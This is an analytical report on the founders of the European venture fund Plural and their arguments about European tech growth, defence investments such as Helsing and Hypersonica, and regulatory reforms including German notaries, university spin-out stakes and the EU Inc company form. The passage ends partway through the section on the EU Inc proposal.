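# What the founders of the venture fund Plural say about European technology, sovereignty and regulation

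## Who are Plural's founders, and what do they think holds European technology back?

Plural is a European venture fund that buys stakes in young companies, mostly in their first rounds of investment, and profits if they grow or are sold. Its four founders launched it in June 2022, and each had already helped run a technology company. Taavet Hinrikus, an Estonian, was the first employee of the internet calling service Skype and in 2010 co-founded Wise, a money-transfer company that went public in 2021, according to 20VC's *Plural Partner, Taavet Hinrikus* (2025). Sten Tamkivi, also Estonian, started a digital media agency at 18, spent more than eight years as an executive at Skype and then co-founded Teleport, which the company Topia bought in 2017. SXSW London's *Sten Tamkivi* gives these dates. Ian Hogarth, who is British, co-founded the live-music service Songkick and, according to Slush's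 *Ian Hogarth*, built it up to 12 million monthly users before turning to investing. He also chairs the British government's AI Security Institute. Khaled Helioui was chief executive of the games company Bigpoint. Stanislavova (2026), in *Estonia’s Plural Raises €1B to Back European Deep Tech*, lists two partners who joined later: Carina Namih, co-founder of the biotech company HelixNano, and Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, a former Uber executive.

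Plural has roughly doubled the amount it raises each time. FF News' *Founders launch Plural, a €250m fund for fellow ‘Unemployables’* put the first fund at €250m, though Plural now says it was €260m. Tech.eu's *Plural launches a new €400M fund to back world-changing startups* reported the second in January 2024. That May, Hinrikus told Smith (2024), in *Wise founder and Plural partner Taavet Hinrikus on scaling European deeptech*, that a further €100m had taken it to €500m, above the original goal of €350m. Plural announced €1bn on 16 November 2026. Dina (2026), in *Plural raises €1bn for Europe’s defence, energy and AI founders*, reports that about two-thirds will go into a third early-stage fund and the rest into a separate pot for companies Plural already owns part of. Tamkivi expects the third fund to make 25 to 35 investments, compared with 31 for the first. That works out at roughly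 €19m to €27m per company before fees, up from about €8m.

Plural gains if Europe follows its founders' advice. When governments, pension funds and other investors put more money into European start-ups, the stakes Plural already holds rise in value. Anyone persuaded that former founders make the best investors also has a reason to invest with Plural, which is made up of former founders. The partners also stand to gain personally, since each puts their own money into every deal they lead. City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK* reports that Hogarth and Hinrikus each controlled 20% of Plural's UK management company until a restructuring in February 2025, which put an Estonian company in charge.

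### Hogarth's argument

Of the four founders, Hogarth gives the longest diagnosis. In *How can Europe build its first trillion dollar start-up?* (2024), he argues that experienced founders are what Europe lacks most. By this he means people who have already started or run a company and who now start another or invest. The Financial Times published the essay on 28 November 2024. Hogarth put an uncut version on his own site, and Plural also has the essay on its site.

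He begins by noting that nine technology companies had reached a value of $1tn by late 2024, eight of them American and the other TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. He counted 33 American companies and four European ones worth $100bn or more. Share prices have moved a good deal since, but in November 2026 Europe still had no trillion-dollar company, and Helioui was talking of finding the first. Smith, in *Old Strengths Are Fueling Europe’s New Decacorns*, a piece for the investment firm EQT, reports that 241 American public companies worth over $10bn were created in the 50 years to 2024, compared with 14 European ones.

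Hogarth thinks this matters because technology companies pay for other things. He writes that after 14 years of sluggish growth, British output was 28% below its earlier trend, a loss that would have been a historic shock had it happened overnight. American output did not stagnate, and the combined market value of seven American technology companies rose by just over 1,600% in 13 years. Taiwan has 24 million people, yet its ten leading technology firms are worth more than the EU's top ten, and its income per head has grown much faster.

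Hogarth's argument here is loose. Market value is what investors will pay for a company's future profits, wherever it earns them, so a 1,600% rise does not measure how much those seven firms added to American growth. The comparison with Taiwan depends heavily on one company, TSMC. Hogarth offers a correlation between a few economies, and he does not try to rule out other possible causes of Britain's stagnation since 2008. Several giant technology companies could still quite plausibly make a country richer, and the British or German government would welcome the tax receipts.

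Hogarth favours experienced founders because he thinks starting a company is a craft that people get better at, and because they also get more ambitious. Elon Musk started an internet city guide in 1995, then an online bank, then a rocket company. Demis Hassabis ran a London games studio that closed after seven years, and later co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Hogarth credits with starting the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks). Hogarth suspects that founders who know how miserable a start-up can be will only start another for a goal that seems worth it.

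Hogarth also sees money as an obstacle. He borrows the idea of a "tech tree" from the computer game Civilization, in which each invention makes others possible, and claims that former founders are the investors most willing to fund a new branch. His example is nuclear fusion. Europe has spent more public money on fusion research than the US and has more fusion scientists, yet in 2024 four American fusion start-ups had each raised over $500m and no European one had. The best-funded American firms took early money from Sam Altman, Vinod Khosla and Bill Gates, all founders. In Europe, he points to Daniel Ek of Spotify, who invested €100m in the defence company Helsing in 2021 when, Hogarth says, nobody else would.

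The fusion figure is out of date. Dina reports that Proxima Fusion, a German company, has since closed a single round of €411m (about $450m). Hogarth led Plural's investment in Proxima. The essay praises Proxima's chief executive by name and calls Plural "my own fund", but doesn't mention that Plural invested in the company. The omission doesn't make the example wrong, because Plural backed Proxima very early and the investors who later put in €411m presumably made up their own minds.

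Last, experienced founders help younger ones refuse to sell. Hogarth points out that a company can't become worth a trillion dollars if it is sold for less first. Sean Parker, who had been fired from his previous start-up, helped Mark Zuckerberg keep control of Facebook's board, so Zuckerberg could turn down Yahoo's $1bn offer in 2006 over his advisers' objections. Ek reportedly refused $1bn from Google for Spotify in 2009, and the company was worth more than $95bn by the time of the essay.

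### How well the examples hold up

Hogarth concedes that nobody understands very well what makes start-ups succeed. His evidence is a set of famous successes, and a different selection could support a different conclusion. Jeff Bezos, Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were all first-time founders, and their companies make up four of the nine on his own list. So a trillion-dollar company doesn't need a repeat founder. This objection is weaker against the later steps of his argument, because someone experienced was often involved, such as Parker at Facebook or Andy Bechtolsheim, the Sun Microsystems co-founder who wrote Google its first cheque.

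The advice not to sell has the same problem. The essay leaves out companies that refused an offer and then declined. Yahoo, the rejected buyer in the Facebook story, turned down $44.6bn from Microsoft in 2008 and sold its main business to Verizon nine years later for about $4.5bn. Two of the companies the essay does include avoided a takeover for reasons other than their own resolve. Google's founders were willing to sell to Yahoo for $5bn in 2002, but Yahoo wouldn't pay that much. Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, the British chip designer, failed because of opposition from regulators. Hogarth is open about both cases.

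Comparing the success rates of second-time and first-time founders with similar ideas and funding, or the returns of founder-run funds and other funds, would settle the matter, but Hogarth gives neither comparison. Plural's own investments suggest a weaker version of his view. Gore-Coty told Butcher (2026, *Plural confirms the rumours of a new €1bn fund*) that repeat founders lead nearly half of the portfolio companies, so first-time founders lead slightly more than half.

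Hogarth's central statistic in the essay is that more than 60% of partners at top Silicon Valley funds were once founders and chief executives, compared with "a dismal 8 per cent" in Europe. Plural had already cited the European figure when it announced its €400m fund in January 2024. In Latitude59's *Our mission with Plural is to have GDP-level impact on Europe*, Tamkivi gave it as the reason for starting the firm. Smith remarked in his Sifted interview that the firm "is never shy" about mentioning it.

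Hinrikus gives a similar picture of Europe, where he says 90% of general partners are former bankers or consultants. The US side of the comparison is less certain. Hogarth's figure is 60%, but Geschwindt, in *Founder-led deep tech investor Plural launches €400M fund*, puts it at about 40%. The difference may be partly because Hogarth's number covers top funds in one region, while Geschwindt's covers the whole country. With either figure, the gap between the US and Europe is at least five to one. Neither figure measures whether founders pick better companies than bankers do, so it is unclear how much the gap matters.

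### DeepMind and Skype

Hogarth bases most of his argument on two sales. One is DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for £400m, four years after it started. He thinks Hassabis sold because Europe lacked "audacious capital" (money from investors willing to wait a decade on a risky bet), whereas Larry Page had all of Google's resources and could offer billions. If a European backer had kept DeepMind independent, he suggests, London might be the centre of AI today.

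DeepMind is an awkward example for a fund like Plural, though, because it already had early investment from former founders, which is mostly what Plural provides. Hogarth reports that Hassabis went straight to Silicon Valley for his first round and raised it from Peter Thiel and Musk. The company still sold four years later. It ran short of the far larger sums that come after the early rounds. Plural's new money for existing holdings is meant to address this problem, but a third of €1bn spread over a whole portfolio is small compared with what Google could spend on one laboratory.

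eBay bought Skype in 2005, when the company was barely three years old and had grown from nothing to 50 million users in two years. Hogarth gives the price as $2.6bn; others say $4.1bn, which includes up to $1.5bn that eBay promised if Skype met its targets. Microsoft later bought it for $8.5bn, and Skype faded. Hogarth believes that an independent Skype could have become Europe's first trillion-dollar technology company and taken the place that Meta holds now. He is guessing how twenty years would have gone, through the arrival of the smartphone and at least one change of business model, and it's hard to know what evidence could count for or against his guess.

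Hinrikus, who was at Skype, gives a different account. In a write-up of a symposium held in London on 5 March 2025, Goldman Sachs (2025) reports him saying that founders then could raise only so much money and early shareholders had no way to sell part of their stake. Today a company can arrange a tender offer, in which new investors buy some shares from employees and early backers while the business stays independent. Hinrikus thinks that with something like that, Skype's founders "would have loved to keep on going", though he adds that everything is easy in retrospect.

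This explanation is more useful than a lack of determination because the cause has since changed. A founder whose entire wealth is in one company's shares has a strong reason to accept a $2.6bn offer. If she can sell a tenth of her shares, that reason weakens, whatever her temperament.

Hinrikus also sees a good side to the sale, which Hogarth mostly passes over. It showed Europeans that people like them could build a valuable global company. It also gave Skype's staff money and a reputation, and they put both into new Estonian firms. Hinrikus says that the country's next unicorns (private companies worth over $1bn) all trace back to Skype. Hogarth writes admiringly of what Skype's alumni did next. Hinrikus went on to Wise, the co-founder Niklas Zennström to the venture firm Atomico, and the engineer Jaan Tallinn to early investments in DeepMind and Anthropic. But Hogarth also laments that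 Europe has too few experienced founders like these, and the sale of Skype is a large part of why it has them. A tender offer might have produced some of the same wealth without Europe losing the company. If Europe banned early exits outright, it would probably have fewer investors of the kind Hogarth wants.

### The price of failure

Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, published a reply within about a week. *Failure Costs* argues that the shortage of founders and the timid capital Hogarth describes result from the cost of closing a project that hasn't worked. It draws on research by two French entrepreneurs, Olivier Coste and Yann Coatanlem. They estimate that a big restructuring costs a large company the equivalent of two to four months' pay per worker in the US, about 24 months' pay in France and 30 in Germany.

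Silicon Continent works through an example. A company can invest $15m in a project that has a one-in-five chance of earning $100m. If the project fails, winding it up costs $1m in California and $10m in Germany. The expected value is

$$0.2 \times 100 - 15 - 0.8 \times C,$$

where $C$ is the cost of winding up, in millions of dollars. That gives a gain of $4.2m in California and a loss of $3m in Germany. Two managers with identical nerve and identical talent should therefore decide differently. One can also turn the sum around and ask how likely success must be before the project is worth trying. The answer is about 16% in California and 23% in Germany, so every project between those two odds goes ahead in one place and dies in the other. Safe projects hardly notice the difference, which fits the old observation that Europe is good at improving existing products and weaker at inventing new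 ones.

Some evidence supports the example. Coste and Coatanlem calculate that high restructuring costs should lower the annual rate of return in Europe by about four percentage points, and European venture funds' annual returns trailed American ones by about five points between 1998 and 2018. Silicon Continent also cites an estimate by the economists Gilbert Cette and Jimmy Lopez that American-style employment law would raise the intensity of research spending by 54% in France and 33% in Germany. The similarity between the two return figures is limited evidence that restructuring costs caused the gap, since a shortage of good investors would also lower returns. The restructuring figures are also rough, because companies don't like to publish what they pay to lay people off, and Silicon Continent concedes that precise data are missing.

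The larger difficulty is that the theory concerns big companies, and Hogarth was writing about start-ups. A venture investor made this point in the comments under the piece. When a start-up fails, limited liability means its backers lose only what they put in, and a fund's returns depend on its few huge winners anyway. The same commenter thought employment law did harm instead by discouraging people from joining start-ups. Someone with ten years' service at a continental firm gives up a large severance payment by leaving, so many sensibly stay.

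The cost of firing people does not explain DeepMind either. It was a London company, and British employment law is among the most flexible in Europe, as Silicon Continent itself notes. The theory does help explain the large-scale funding. Google could put so much money into a laboratory with no product because it was big enough to absorb the loss if the bet failed, and it has closed plenty of projects since. Hogarth asks why no European investor backed Hassabis on that scale. One reasonable answer is that the natural candidates were Europe's large companies, and a failed bet of that size would have cost them far more to unwind. On that reading, the two explanations are compatible, with Hogarth's applying to the first few million and Coste and Coatanlem's to the billions.

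Neither says much about the technology champions Europe already has. Centre for European Reform's *Europe has produced tech champions* describes several. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, got ahead by buying the best parts from specialist suppliers while its rival Nikon tried to develop the technology in-house. ASML also drew on decades of public research and billions from customers such as Intel and TSMC. Nokia and Ericsson built their businesses on a mobile-phone standard that European governments and companies had agreed together. Hogarth also cites ASML, as proof that patience is rewarded, but much of that patience came from governments and customers, and repeat founders don't feature in this account. The think tank is also concerned about Europe's results, noting that its share of the global technology, media and telecoms industry, by market value, fell from 30% in 2000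 to 7% in 2024.

### Where the partners differ

All four founders want more money to reach people attempting difficult things, but they differ more over what has been in the way than over the remedy. Hogarth's account is the most psychological, ending with a call for "harder-edged ambition" and for founders and investors to hold their nerve. Hinrikus puts more weight on who the investors are and what they will fund. He told the Goldman Sachs audience that he has nothing against bankers in later rounds, but thinks a founder is better off starting with an investor who has been through the same difficulties. He also complained that European funds will finance another subscription-software company but shy away from hard engineering. He doesn't see ambition as the problem, saying that young Europeans now have the ambition they lacked twenty years ago.

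Tamkivi emphasises costs and borders. He told reporters in November 2026 that a software company can often prove its idea with €1.5m, but a hardware company may need well over $20m to reach its first technical milestone, and only a handful of European cities can supply a round that large. A year earlier, Uuk and Tamkivi (2025), in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, blamed national paperwork and a single market still divided at each border. Hogarth acknowledges these obstacles too, but says the most driven founders "blast through" them. The article gives bureaucracy more weight than Hogarth does, but it may not fully represent Tamkivi's view of Europe's problems, because it was partly a defence of AI rules and his co-author works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI.

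Helioui has said less publicly. In November he said that when Plural started, investors saw anyone building a fusion reactor or a space company in Europe as too risky to back, but that those founders are now among the most sought-after in the world. In a statement that month, reported in *Plural raises €1bn to back Europe's frontier technology founders* (Young, 2026), Plural blamed a lack of capital at scale and said that ambition and talent had not been the problem. That explanation is quite different from Hogarth's closing appeal two years earlier, and closer to what the DeepMind story supports.

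The funding shortage has eased, at least by Plural's count. More than 100 European companies raised $100m or more in a single round in 2026. Gore-Coty, a partner but not one of the four founders, says that a decade ago a European start-up had to call American investors to raise $10m, and that it now has to do so at around $200m. He still sees a lack of money for large companies whose next milestone is technical and whose sales are years away. He would look to pension funds and to governments, as customers, to provide it, because he says each euro a state commits to a company like Helsing can bring in several more from private investors.

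## What do they mean by sovereignty, and why do they back defence companies?

Hogarth was writing about what governments should do for technology companies four years before Plural existed. In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, he predicted that progress in machine learning would push states to protect their own industries. The country that invested best might end up the richest, and the one that invested earliest might gain military supremacy. He thought the most important effect could be that AI would speed up science, so a leading country might, for instance, be the first to build a working fusion reactor.

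Most countries also had a tax problem. The seven companies that Hogarth saw as leading the field were all American or Chinese, and they paid little tax abroad. Another country could therefore lose jobs to automation without gaining the revenue to support the people who lost them. Hogarth quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expected such countries to become economically dependent on whichever country supplied their software. Hogarth thought this would be a new kind of colonialism.

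He listed nine things a government could do about it, roughly from most to least common. Funding university research came first, becoming a big customer of domestic companies was in the middle, and blocking foreign takeovers and nationalising companies came towards the end. He expected governments to move down the list, and Britain has. Under a law in force since 2022, buyers must notify the government before taking over certain AI companies, and ministers can block the deal. He wrongly predicted that the US government would not bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon because it would want them strong against China. It has since sued both.

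DeepMind was also Hogarth's main example in 2018. He asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale to Google, or should even buy the laboratory back. He admired Google as an owner, and he accepted that an independent DeepMind would have needed close to half a billion dollars over the following four years, which few investors would then have given a company with no revenue. This weakens the case for blocking the sale, which would have kept DeepMind British without paying for its computers or staff. Hogarth also wanted the state to spend far more. Britain had planned to spend about £500m on AI over several years, and he asked what would happen if it spent something closer to its annual defence budget of £45bn.

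Hogarth didn't want the competition to last. He hoped AI would become a global public good under a non-profit international body, something between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He thought it naive to expect that straight away, so in the meantime he favoured "AI Patriotism" for smaller countries. The term comes from George Orwell's distinction between a defensive attachment to one's own country and a nationalism that seeks power over others. Hogarth argued that if Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea were stronger, they could help set the terms of a global arrangement. He didn't explain why a country that had spent heavily to gain an advantage would later hand it to an international body.

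### Helsing and the case for defence

Helsing is a Munich company that sells AI software and drones to European armed forces. Gundbert Scherf, a former senior official at the German defence ministry, founded it in 2021 with Torsten Reil, a former games executive, and Niklas Köhler, a physicist. Its software combines data from drones, radar, satellites and cameras into one live picture and leaves the important decisions to people, according to *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). The company also makes the HX-2, a drone that looks for a target and flies into it. According to the research firm Sacra, Helsing said in January 2026 that it was delivering several hundred HX-2s a month to Ukraine.

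Helioui, in *Why we invested in Helsing*, says he had seen for himself how badly equipped most democracies are to secure their own sovereignty. He adds that several people at Plural grew up on the repressive side of the Iron Curtain, and that 100 million Europeans live on NATO's eastern flank, beside Russia's war on Ukraine. He concludes that Europe urgently needs its own world-class defence companies, run by teams with European values. His short statement makes a good case for spending more on defence but doesn't explain why the supplier has to be European, when most of Europe had bought American weapons for decades.

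Plural's *Helsing* page describes the company's mission as technological leadership, so that democracies "are free to make sovereign decisions and control their ethical standards". Sovereignty in this sense means a government can decide how to use a weapon without asking the country that supplied it. This matters more for software than for shells, because a supplier can change or withdraw software after the sale.

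Hogarth was involved with Helsing from the start, and Helioui followed him by investing in its first round. That was probably before Plural launched, since Tamkivi has said the partners began investing in defence before they set up the firm. Hogarth later said that nobody else would fund Helsing when Daniel Ek put in €100m. He presumably meant that nobody else would invest that much, since Helioui had also backed the company.

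Plural then invested in at least three more Helsing rounds. The law firm POELLATH, which advised an existing investor, lists Plural among the backers of a €450m round led by the American firm General Catalyst. Plural invested again in June 2025, when Ek's investment company led a €600m round that valued Helsing at about €12bn. On 13 July 2026 Helsing (2026) announced another $1.8bn at a valuation of $18bn, with Plural again among the investors. Dina calls Helsing Europe's largest defence start-up.

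### Cheap missiles and slow buyers

Tamkivi's case for defence depends more on cost. In *Why we invested in Frankenburg Technologies*, he writes that drones costing €50,000 or less are destroying €5m tanks in Ukraine, and that Russia sends about 500 drones a day. The best existing air-defence missiles cost between €400,000 and €4m each. Frankenburg, which has Estonian founders, makes a small guided missile to shoot down drones, and Tamkivi says it costs a tenth as much as the alternatives.

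On those figures, firing one missile at each of 500 drones would cost at least €200m a day with existing missiles and €20m with Frankenburg's. Each Frankenburg missile would still cost €40,000 or more, about the price of the more expensive drones, so the attacker could spend less than the defender. The defender may accept that cost to save a power station. All of these numbers come from an investor in the company, and the saving depends on how often the missiles hit.

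Tamkivi also gives sovereignty a more practical meaning. Frankenburg has designed its production line to fit in storage containers, so a country could make the missiles on its own soil. He cites Germany's foreign minister, who had just said that Germany had no air-defence missiles left in its stocks to give Ukraine. A country in that position depends on whoever can make more, no matter how many it was able to buy before.

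He doesn't think sovereignty always requires weapons. In August 2025 he told Sifted that technology companies could more easily fix an army's logistics, procurement and supply chains. His example was Labrys, a London company whose software checks people's identities, gives them tasks and pays them. In *Why we invested in Labrys*, Tamkivi says armies use most modern military technology in combat about 1% of the time, and that Labrys is useful for the other 99%. Ukraine's emergency services used the software after the Kakhovka dam was breached.

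In *Why I invested in Hypersonica*, Hogarth argues for a more aggressive weapon. Hypersonica is developing missiles that travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight, which makes them hard to stop. In February 2026 Hogarth described watching the first test flight, in Arctic Norway, of a vehicle that had been only a concept nine months earlier. He says Russia and China both claim to have such weapons ready for use, while Europe mass-produces almost no very long-range missiles. He expects Hypersonica's missiles to cost a few million each, compared with hundreds of millions for an aircraft that could strike the same target.

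Hogarth presents the missile as a deterrent, which fits his earlier preference for defensive patriotism. But most people would not call a weapon defensive if it was built to hit targets deep inside another country. He acknowledges that it could be misused, and he trusts the two founders to prevent this because he considers them unusually serious about ethics. However good their character may be, it offers little protection once a government owns the missiles. Founders can also lose control of a company or sell it. Hogarth thought just as highly of DeepMind's founders, who sold theirs to Google.

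*Resilience Conference 2025* (Biggs, 2025) reports that Helioui and Tamkivi used the defence-technology event to ask for a "single door" through which founders in the EU could offer technology to defence organisations. Helioui joked that governments forgive the old manufacturers for delivering a fighter jet ten years late and billions over budget. Tamkivi told officials that "the biggest risk we can take right now is not taking risks". He wanted start-ups to get a chance at contracts of a meaningful size, because otherwise Europe would keep relying on other countries for its defence.

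This complaint about procurement is reasonable. A start-up with two years of cash can't wait five for a contract, so a slow buyer excludes it without rejecting its product. But a venture fund expects most of its investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest, whereas an army can't make up for a missile that doesn't work with the success of another. Governments could take more risk on prototypes and small orders and still be strict about what they buy in bulk.

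### British, EU or European?

In 2018 Hogarth was mostly concerned with Britain. He wanted it to play a larger role in the world "independent of America and China", and he discussed Germany and France as other countries with their own plans. By 2026 he was writing about a "sovereign capability for Europe". His evidence includes an Anglo-German defence agreement, a British hypersonics programme, the German coalition's plans and a NATO framework. Neither Britain nor Norway, where Hypersonica flew its test, is in the EU. Helioui and Tamkivi refer to NATO's eastern flank. The partners therefore seem to use "Europe" to mean a group of European democracies including Britain, although the "single door" they asked for at the conference was for founders in the EU.

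No government represents that group. National parliaments pay for weapons, and national governments decide who may buy them. Germany builds the Eurofighter jet with Britain, Italy and Spain, and for years it held up British sales of the jet to Saudi Arabia. If the British army relied on a German drone, it would depend somewhat less on Washington and somewhat more on Berlin. Many people in London would prefer that, but it isn't independence. None of Plural's four partners has said much about who would decide in a dispute.

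Dina points out that a lot of the money in Helsing's latest round came from American banks and a Canadian pension fund, though the company sells sovereignty to European governments. Helsing replies that it remains "predominantly European-owned". The latest round is consistent with that, since $1.8bn buys only about a tenth of a company worth $18bn, but American firms had invested in earlier rounds too. Ek and Tom Enders, a former chief executive of Airbus, chair the board, and the head of General Catalyst's European business sits on it. For a defence ministry, ownership probably matters less than where Helsing keeps its code and factories and which country's export laws cover them.

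Tamkivi wants European companies to sell worldwide rather than mainly to Europeans. At a conference in Warsaw in April 2026, Resilience Media reported, he called for "global champions in respective fields that just happen to come from Europe" and said it was a misconception that Europe needs to build "tech for Europe". He also urged Poland to treat its defence start-ups as a future source of growth, as Estonia does. He said young technology companies produce 4–5% of Estonia's national output. In a press release quoted by Estonia.ee, Hinrikus said that "changed power dynamics" had given Europe an opportunity it must not miss.

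Exports make weapons cheaper because the maker can spread its development costs over more orders. But in a war, a country may have to wait behind foreign customers unless its contract gives it priority.

### Can governments pick winners?

Hogarth went further in a January 2026 interview with the Sunday Times, saying that governments should direct their spending at a few likely winners. He rejected the idea of technology as a "big happy positive sum game", in which one country's progress benefits everyone. He pointed to Germany's €1 trillion programme for defence and infrastructure, and to a British advance market commitment, a promise to buy £100m of AI chips if they meet a set specification.

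The British scheme is an unusual example of picking winners, because the government chooses a product and lets any company that can make it compete for the money. Officials have to know what they need, which is easier than knowing which company will succeed. The commitment is also small, at less than a tenth of what Helsing raised in one round.

In 2018 Hogarth reported that Conservative MPs always answered him with British Leyland, the carmaker that the government rescued in 1975 and which went on losing money and customers. His own favourite precedent, Concorde, has a similar history. He mentions it twice in his Hypersonica article as proof that Europe can lead. Concorde did lead in technology, but Britain and France spent enormous sums on it and only their own national airlines ever bought any. British and French support for Airbus turned out much better. Airbus now sells more airliners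 than Boeing, and it had to win orders from foreign airlines to get there.

Helioui's joke about fighter jets is also an argument against champions. Governments protected most of the manufacturers he was mocking for decades because they were too important to fail. If states now choose Helsing and make it indispensable, its products could be just as late and expensive by 2045. The partners want Europe to choose better companies this time, but they haven't said how it would drop one that stopped performing.

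The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies AI's effects on society, objects to the race itself. It uses Hogarth's term "AI nationalism" for rhetoric that treats AI as a zero-sum game, in which the winner dominates every other nation economically, politically and militarily. The criticism fits some American officials better than it fits Hogarth in 2018, when he said he used "arms race" mostly as a figure of speech and quoted a researcher on how much American and Chinese companies gained from investing in each other. The Sunday Times remark is blunter, and it's wrong as a general claim about technology, because a cancer drug invented in one country also works in others.

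His case is stronger in defence, because an army's strength matters only relative to its opponent's. The International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) is probably the best reply to the critics. The Estonian think tank argues that European allies must be able to use military AI, including the most advanced models, without the US, and that American dominance of the industry makes this hard. A country that can't import something in a crisis has good reason to pay extra to make it at home, even if the factory would lose money in peacetime. But the think tank proposes a whole European AI industry, which is a broader aim than a few champions.

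Germany's order for Helsing's drones shows how a government can back a company without depending on it. In February 2026 the German armed forces placed a first order worth €269m, with options that could have taken it to €1.46bn. Parliament's budget committee then capped the total at €1bn per producer and required its own approval for further purchases, according to Sacra. Helsing gets enough work to expand production, and parliament can refuse further purchases if the drones disappoint. Germany can also turn to other companies. Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion* reports that Quantum Systems, another German drone maker, had raised $1.2bn the week before.

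### What Plural gains from state orders

At July's price, every 1% of Helsing was worth $180m, and Plural's entire first fund was about €250m, so even a small stake could decide how well that fund does. Investors paying that price are counting on many orders that haven't been placed yet, and nearly all the likely customers are governments. If Germany bought drones up to the full €1bn cap, the revenue would be only about 6% of Helsing's valuation, and much of it would go on making the drones.

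Hogarth and Helioui backed the company early, when many European investors avoided weapons, and Hogarth was involved before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made defence popular. That suggests they believed the argument before it was an easy way to make money. Their proposals for a single entry point and faster contracts would help any start-up with a good product, including Plural's competitors. But directing public money to a few likely winners would mostly help companies that are already large and well connected, and Helsing is the clearest example in Europe.

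## Which rules do they want changed, and what have they said about the EU AI Act?

Hogarth wants governments to spend more on technology, but he is fairly relaxed about how they regulate it. In his 2024 essay, he writes that "Regulation isn't the core problem". He accepts that European founders face more bureaucracy than Americans do, but he considers it a smaller problem than the shortage of experienced founders because the most driven people he knows get through it anyway. His examples are Hélène Huby of The Exploration Company, a space company, and Francesco Sciortino of Proxima Fusion.

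Both of them raised money. An investor is much less likely to know people who gave up over the paperwork or moved to California before they started. So Hogarth's examples show that some people get past the bureaucracy, but not how many it stops.

### Notaries and university stakes

One of the two things Hogarth wants changed is the German notary system. In Germany a notary has to certify the founding of a limited company and most changes in its ownership. Hogarth's example is tl;dv, a Cologne start-up that makes an AI meeting assistant. It raised €85,000 and then paid a notary bill of €40,000, or 47% of the investment, because one of the backers was foreign.

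This is an extreme case that the company shared on LinkedIn, and Hogarth doesn't give the usual cost. But it shows why angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies, suffer most. The same bill would be 0.8% of a €5m round, and a venture firm has staff to deal with it. Angel investors take part in smaller rounds and don't have those staff. Hogarth claims that high costs and cumbersome rules have "completely destroyed" angel investing in Germany. That is surely too strong, but he admits that he has always set a higher bar for German companies because of them.

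That admission makes it harder to rank regulation so low. Hogarth most wants busy former founders as angel investors, and he says these rules put off exactly those people. If he is right, regulation is part of the reason young companies get so little money from experienced founders.

Hogarth also wants universities to take a smaller share when their researchers start a company based on their work. He says that some European universities take as much as 40%. He cites a survey by Spinout.fyi, which researches these policies, in which Oxford's average was 27%, whereas Stanford typically asks for 1–5%. Stanford companies were worth more than $530bn by 2002, and Oxford's spin-outs had reached $8.4bn by 2021. He asks whether a university would rather have 5% of $500bn ($25bn) or 27% of $8.4bn (about $2.3bn).

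The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that Stanford's companies grew larger because the university took small stakes. They had Silicon Valley's investors, engineers and customers nearby, and would probably have outgrown Oxford's whatever share Stanford took. The two totals also cover different kinds of company. The Oxford figure includes only spin-outs, while Hogarth's Stanford examples include Hewlett-Packard, which two graduates started in 1939, decades before Stanford had an office to license its research.

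For a smaller stake of 5% to be worth the same $2.3bn, Oxford's companies would have to be worth about $45bn, or 5.4 times as much as they were. That is a large increase to expect from one change in the terms, though far smaller than the sixtyfold gap in Hogarth's example.

A better argument for smaller stakes is that they leave more of the company for the founders. Suppose a company sells 20% of itself in each of three funding rounds. Its founders end up with 49% if the university took 5% at the start, and 37% if it took 27%. Several scientists may have to split the founders' share, and some might reasonably decide to keep their university jobs. Comparing spin-outs from the same university before and after it cut its stake would show how much this matters, but Hogarth has no such comparison.

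The stakes universities take in spin-outs aren't really regulation either, since Oxford could change its terms without a new law. A British government review has recommended better terms for spin-outs, but Hogarth thinks it should have gone further.

### One company form for 27 countries

Hinrikus has also endorsed a much larger reform called EU Inc, an optional company form with one set of rules, valid across the EU. Each of the EU's 27 members now has its own company law, so a start-up's shares, its public register and its employees' stock options all follow national rules. An investor who knows Swedish law may need a Portuguese lawyer to buy a small stake in a company in Lisbon. Supporters also call EU Inc the 28th regime, since it would exist alongside the 27 national ones.

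Andreas Klinger, an investor who helped start the campaign, told two stories about the problem in Tech.eu's *Entrepreneurs and investors launch EU Inc*. A well-known angel had agreed to back an education company, but pulled out a few weeks before the deal closed because he noticed the company was a German limited company and didn't want to spend his Christmas holiday on the paperwork. Another angel was considering putting $20,000 into a Slovenian company. His lawyer said it was doable but wanted to bring in a local lawyer and spend an afternoon explaining the differences, and the angel decided the investment wasn't worth the time.

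The law allowed both investments, but the difficulty was the cost of understanding an unfamiliar system, which is about the same for a small investment as for a large one. American start-ups largely avoid this by registering in Delaware, whose company law investors across the country already know. EU Inc's *European Inc. Petition* asked for something similar in Europe, with a standard investment process, a single stock-option scheme and simpler operations across borders. Founders could register a company online, in English, within 48 hours.

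Hinrikus was among the first to sign, in October 2024, along with Niklas Zennström of Skype and Atomico, Patrick Collison of Stripe and Ilkka Paananen of the games company Supercell. The twelve early signatories named in Tech.eu's report don't include Hogarth, Tamkivi or Helioui. They may still have signed, because the list is only a selection and the campaign now has more than 26,000 signatories. Hogarth's essay, published in November 2024, doesn't mention EU Inc. Tamkivi has complained about the same problem, a single market that is still divided at each border.

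Hinrikus and Tamkivi come from Estonia, which already has part of what the campaign proposes, because people there have been able to register companies online for years. But fast registration at home doesn't help much if a French investor doesn't know Estonian company law. Britain is outside the EU, so the reform would not directly help a company that stayed registered in London.

### The campaign turns against the bill

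The European Commission published its proposal on 18 March 2026 and asked the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, to agree on it by the end of the year. The proposal included online registration within 48 hours, more flexible company rules and a European stock-option scheme. Tech.eu called it "a major step forward", but founders and investors soon worried that governments would weaken it.

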